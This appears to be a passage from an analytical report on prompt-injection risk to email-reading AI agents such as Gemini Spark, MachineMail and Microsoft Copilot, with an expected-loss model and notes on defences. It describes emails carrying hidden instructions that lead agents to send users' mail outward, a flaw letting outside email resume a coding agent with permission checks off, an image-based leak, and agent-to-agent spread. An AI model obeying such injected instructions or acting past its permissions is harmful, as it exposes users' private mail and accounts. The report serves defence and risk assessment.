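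Gemini Spark, which Google announced in May 2026, is the clearest example of an agent that can send mail after approval. Users choose whether to turn it on, and Google designed it to ask before "high-stakes actions" such as sending email. As of August it required an Ultra subscription and was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. These limits must keep its audience far below the Gemini app's 950 million users.

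Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that an email may contain malicious instructions the user cannot see, and that these could make the agent send the user's mail to an outside service without the user knowing. Google lists several safeguards, including approval before Spark sends messages or changes data, but says they do not guarantee protection. If a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop a mistake.

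Google also advises people to avoid tasks that involve sensitive information. This is hard to do when the product's first suggested use is to "declutter your inbox", because few people could say in advance which of their messages are sensitive.

Spark can run tasks at set times or when something happens, such as a flight delay. Google says that Gemini "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. But Google also suggests telling Gemini to sort incoming messages, which directs it to read mail from any stranger who writes. An attacker then does not need to guess what the user will ask, which was the main obstacle for attacks that depend on a search.

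### Agents with their own addresses

A newer kind of service gives an agent its own email address. MachineMail launched in early November 2026. It gives agents real inboxes they can use to sign up for services, receive login codes and reply to anyone, according to Neely's *Anyone can email your agent (MachineMail)* (2026). AgenticMail, whose flaw let outside email resume a coding agent with permission checks off, also offers phone numbers. Google's Spark similarly has a dedicated Gmail address where users can send it tasks, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026).

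An agent with its own address has one safety advantage over an agent that reads a person's mailbox. Its inbox does not start with years of private letters, contracts and password resets, so an attacker who takes over the agent may find little to steal there. The advantage shrinks if the agent uses the address to open accounts, because the inbox will then receive their login codes. The agent may also have access to files or a company database through other tools.

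The disadvantage is that an agent with its own mailbox is supposed to receive instructions by email, so malicious ones are harder to spot. In a person's mailbox, an email that gives orders to an AI looks odd, and the owner may notice it. But a customer and a criminal may send an agent nearly identical requests to change a delivery address, and there may be no person who reads either of them.

An agent is safest if it accepts instructions only from its owner, a check that AgenticMail had left out. But this restriction would defeat much of the purpose of MachineMail, whose agents are meant to correspond with anyone. MachineMail instead treats each incoming message as untrusted and scores it for hostile intent before the agent reads it. Neely calls this scoring "an admission of what an agent inbox is". The scoring is a filter, and in tests filters have stopped anywhere from about one attack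 in 20 to nearly all of them.

Neely suggests that before using any agent, companies ask what can reach it and whose authority it acts with. AgentKit, another product launched that week, runs each of the agent's actions with the permissions of the person who granted access instead of through a shared account. This prevents one compromised agent from reaching everything the shared account could reach. It does not protect the person who granted access, since an injected instruction would still have that person's full authority. The rule that David C passed on is stricter because it would limit the agent's authority to that of whoever wrote the email.

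### Why exposure does not follow the count

The risk from a group of agents depends on three things besides their number. For each agent *i*, let m_i be the number of malicious emails it reads in a year, p_i the chance that it obeys one of them, and d_i the average loss when it does. The expected loss for the whole group is then

L = Σ m_i · p_i · d_i

Permissions mostly affect d. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false summary costs its victim $10 on average, because most people check the message or lose nothing, while a false invoice forwarded by an agent costs $10,000. If m and p are the same for both, 1,000 agents that can forward mail create as much expected loss as a million that can only summarise. So 1.5 billion people with access to summaries could account for less expected loss than a far smaller number of agents that can act.

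The value of m depends on who can write to the mailbox and whether the agent reads what they send. An agent that handles job applications or customer complaints routinely reads mail from strangers. A company that uses Copilot can set Microsoft's rule that stops it from using external email, which brings m close to zero for outside attackers.

The chance that a malicious email reaches an agent also depends on whom attackers choose. About 30 million of 470 million Microsoft 365 seats have Copilot, so an email sent to a random user has roughly a one in 16 chance of reaching someone who has it. But Copilot seats are concentrated in certain organisations. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and staff, HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats, and Volkswagen plans to provide it to more than 330,000 employees. Microsoft and its customers announce large deployments publicly, so an attacker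 can pick such an organisation and expect many or most of the recipients to have the same agent.

Concentration also makes it easier for an instruction to spread from one agent to another. In the earlier illustration, where one recipient in ten was vulnerable, each affected agent had to send more than 50 infected messages for the instruction to keep spreading. If every colleague has the same vulnerable agent, the threshold falls to five.

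A flaw in a widely used product can expose many users at once. The ReLeak flaw that leaked data through an image remained open for about three months after Cato's team reported it to Microsoft. During that time, it could in principle have affected any of the 30 million seats. That is an upper limit, because a seat was at risk only if a malicious email reached the mailbox and Copilot retrieved it.

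One benefit of a shared product is that the vendor can repair it for every customer at once, as Microsoft did with ReLeak. Small applications with few users are less attractive targets, but their flaws can persist in old copies. A million people using one large vendor's agent are likely to be exposed together for a few months, while the same number spread over hundreds of small applications would be exposed at different times, some of them indefinitely.

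Protection also varies by licence. Microsoft's filter for prompt injection in email comes with E5 and E7, so a company that gets Copilot through E7 also gets the filter. A company that adds Copilot to a cheaper licence may not have it. Two organisations with the same number of seats can therefore differ in p, in m and in how soon they would notice an attack.

### Whether organisations know which agents read their mail

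No survey appears to have asked organisations which of their agents can read email, so the evidence is indirect. The Hacker News' *The Third-Party Agent Problem* (2026) reported in October that nearly 1,000 third-party products with built-in AI were outside single sign-on in the environments it covered. Single sign-on lets staff use one company login for many services and gives the security team a record of which services they use, so the team may not know about products outside it.

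Many of those products may have no access to mail, and the environments were not a representative sample of companies. A product missing from the login system can still be visible elsewhere, since an email provider normally keeps a record of the outside applications that have permission to open a mailbox. Still, the finding suggests that a company that checks only its login system would have an incomplete list.

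Microsoft's products also suggest that companies don't know about all their agents. In October, Microsoft expanded a security service called Perception with tools to find agents on a company's computers and in its cloud accounts. Customers who already knew about all their agents would have little use for these tools. Microsoft sells them, so it has a reason to see a need, but Agent 365's register of 50 million agents also cannot include an agent that an employee installed privately and never reported.

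A company cannot limit the actions of an agent it has not found, and an employee who connects a work mailbox to a personal assistant may not realise they should tell anyone. This matters for defence because, in tests, limits on an agent's actions stopped far more attacks than instructions or labels did. Microsoft told investors that it takes a similar approach, enforcing permissions and monitoring outside the model to "separate intelligence from authority".
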